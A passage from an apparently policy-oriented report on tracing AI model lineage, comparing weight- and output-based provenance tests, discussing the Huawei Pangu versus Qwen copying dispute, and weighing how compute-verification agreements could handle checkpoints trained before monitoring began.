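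*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the singular values of the attention weights, which measure how strongly each weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. The table shows the scores of the three approaches, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means there is no result for that kind of change.

| Test | Errors | Continued pretraining | Upcycling | Merging |
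|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Found all 69 related pairs | Detected after 750 billion tokens | – | – |
| Zhang and Goldstein | None on LeaFBench | Detected in DeepSeek-V3.1 | Detected in two Qwen models | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Unrelated OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 | 0.95 after 750 billion tokens | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All three need the weights of both models, and they show only that two models are related. Zhang and Goldstein say that their test can't tell which of two relatives is closer to a third. A merge of three DeepSeek models would look related to every model in the family, and the test would not show how the merge was made. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if the two were then trained separately. If two countries happened to use the same random number generator and seed, the test could flag their models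 although neither had inherited any training. Deriving the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, avoids this.

These tests do not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat a student model that starts from its own random weights as independent of its teacher.

### Comparing only what the models write

Most closed models are available only through an interface that returns text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that works through such an interface and relies on the observation that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. The tester sends the same random prompts to a suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. If the suspect's outputs match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match the closest control's, the tester concludes that the suspect is a descendant of the possible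 parent.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that a model's owner can use to check whether somebody else's service runs on that model. The owner needs token probabilities from its own model but only ordinary replies from the service. The test assumes that the provider doesn't filter or alter replies to the test prompts, but a state hiding an ancestor might well do so. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrates on 32 open models from nine developers and compares each suspect model with 33 candidate ancestors. This kind of search can't identify a parent that isn't among the candidates.

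Outputs are weaker evidence than weights, because models trained separately on similar text often give similar answers. In the Llama experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its own ancestor, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier output-based methods. One gave the unrelated OPT-6.7B a perfect similarity score with Llama 2 and a merged descendant of Llama 2 only 0.09. The other scored the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B at 0.997. These methods competed with their own, which could bias the test, but the errors are large. A match in outputs may also come from distillation, so it can't by itself show that weights were copied.

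A developer can also plant a mark in its own model before release, such as a secret prompt that triggers a particular answer. These marks often don't survive changes to the weights. *CTCC* (2025) reports that one type, HashChain, stopped working in a merge even when the marked model made up 80 per cent of it. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a mark that was still detectable after pruning, with an AUC above 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That level of accuracy is enough to raise suspicion but not to prove a violation. Marks also can't identify ancestors that developers released without them.

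### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. TMTPost (2025) reports that the author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. A version of the paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors.

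Yoon and colleagues compute the standard deviation of each of the four attention matrices in every layer of a model. The standard deviation measures how widely a matrix's numbers vary. This gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then rescale the curves and measure how closely two models' curves correlate. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

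The accusers supported the claim with known cases. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-70B kept curves almost identical to the original's. The curves of an MoE that Alibaba had upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B matched the original's less closely. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also looked alike. According to TMTPost, the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

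Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had trained it entirely on its own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. Using such code would explain the copyright notice, since developers can reuse the program that runs a model without reusing its weights. The Decoder notes that the GitHub analysis later disappeared. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news, mentions a former employee's claim that Huawei had reused elements of Qwen.

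The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and smooth curves that short can resemble each other by chance or because two developers used similar training recipes. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, close to the figure the accusation is based on.

Later researchers disagree about how good the method is. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested it on more than 110 pairs of models and found that scores for unrelated models overlapped with scores for models from the same series. But they agree that it gives high scores to models that share a base, the relationship HonestAGI alleged. On LeaFBench, the method found 99 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Even at that rate, comparing twelve unrelated models, which make 66 pairs, would have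 about an even chance of producing at least one false match. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it did not show that Huawei had copied Qwen.

A stronger test is possible because both companies have published their weights. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among the 25 models they compared, listed under "models of unclear origin", but they offer no verdict on it in their discussion. They also caution that their method isn't meant for making direct accusations. Huawei could provide more conclusive evidence with a training transcript that shows random initial weights and the first few checkpoints.

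Even if the allegation is true, Qwen's compute might say little about how capable Pangu is. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. In the OLMoE experiments, an MoE trained from scratch overtook an upcycled one after about 600 billion tokens, so over a run as long as Huawei's, the share of Qwen's compute credited to Pangu would probably be close to zero or negative. The allegation matters much more if Huawei also overstated the length of its run, which the weight tests can't detect. Checking the length requires a training transcript. Choi and colleagues found that their memorisation test could flag segments in which a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

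### Checkpoints older than an agreement

Weight tests need a candidate ancestor to compare with. When a state secretly builds on its own unreleased model, foreign inspectors have no candidate, so they depend on transcripts and chip records. Those don't exist for training done before monitoring began.

The inspections in Shavit's design show whether a chip owner broke the rules in the past few months. If a state finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run a year before an agreement took effect, inspectors would find no trace of it on the chips. The state could easily keep the weights, because at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware outside the system.

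The random-start rule still limits what the owner can do with such a model. If every monitored run must begin from a generator's output or from the end of another verified run, a state can't openly continue training an old checkpoint. Applied strictly, the rule would also bar every developer from building on any model made before the agreement, including published ones such as Kimi K2. Governments would probably resist that because they would have to repeat training they had already paid for.

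A register of old checkpoints would be a less drastic solution. On the day an agreement took effect, each party would submit the hashes of its large checkpoints and declare the compute used for each. Later runs could start from a registered checkpoint, and its compute would count in the lineage sum. Inspectors couldn't fully verify the old figures, because the strongest checks require developers to have derived their seeds from the data and logged a commitment in advance. But if the developers had kept their data and intermediate checkpoints, inspectors could still re-run segments and look for memorisation. For a checkpoint without such records, a trusted laboratory could measure its loss and calculate its from-scratch-equivalent compute, which would show roughly how much capability the party had started with.

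A state might leave its best checkpoint off the register. It then couldn't train that checkpoint on monitored chips without explaining the saved weights. Shavit suggests that inspectors could check saved weights from ordinary use in a similar way, so running the model on those chips would also be risky. The state could still run it on unmonitored hardware to write training text for a new model with a genuinely random start. The new model would pass both the random-start check and the weight tests. Inspectors would see the text in the transcript, but the transcript wouldn't prove which model had written it. The number of unmonitored chips would limit the amount of text, but Shavit points out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features that monitoring needs.

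Developers can reduce this problem before any agreement exists. Shavit recommends that companies start publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs now and help one another verify them. If a company did so with data-derived seeds, inspectors could examine the history of its checkpoints years later, even if nobody had monitored its chips at the time.
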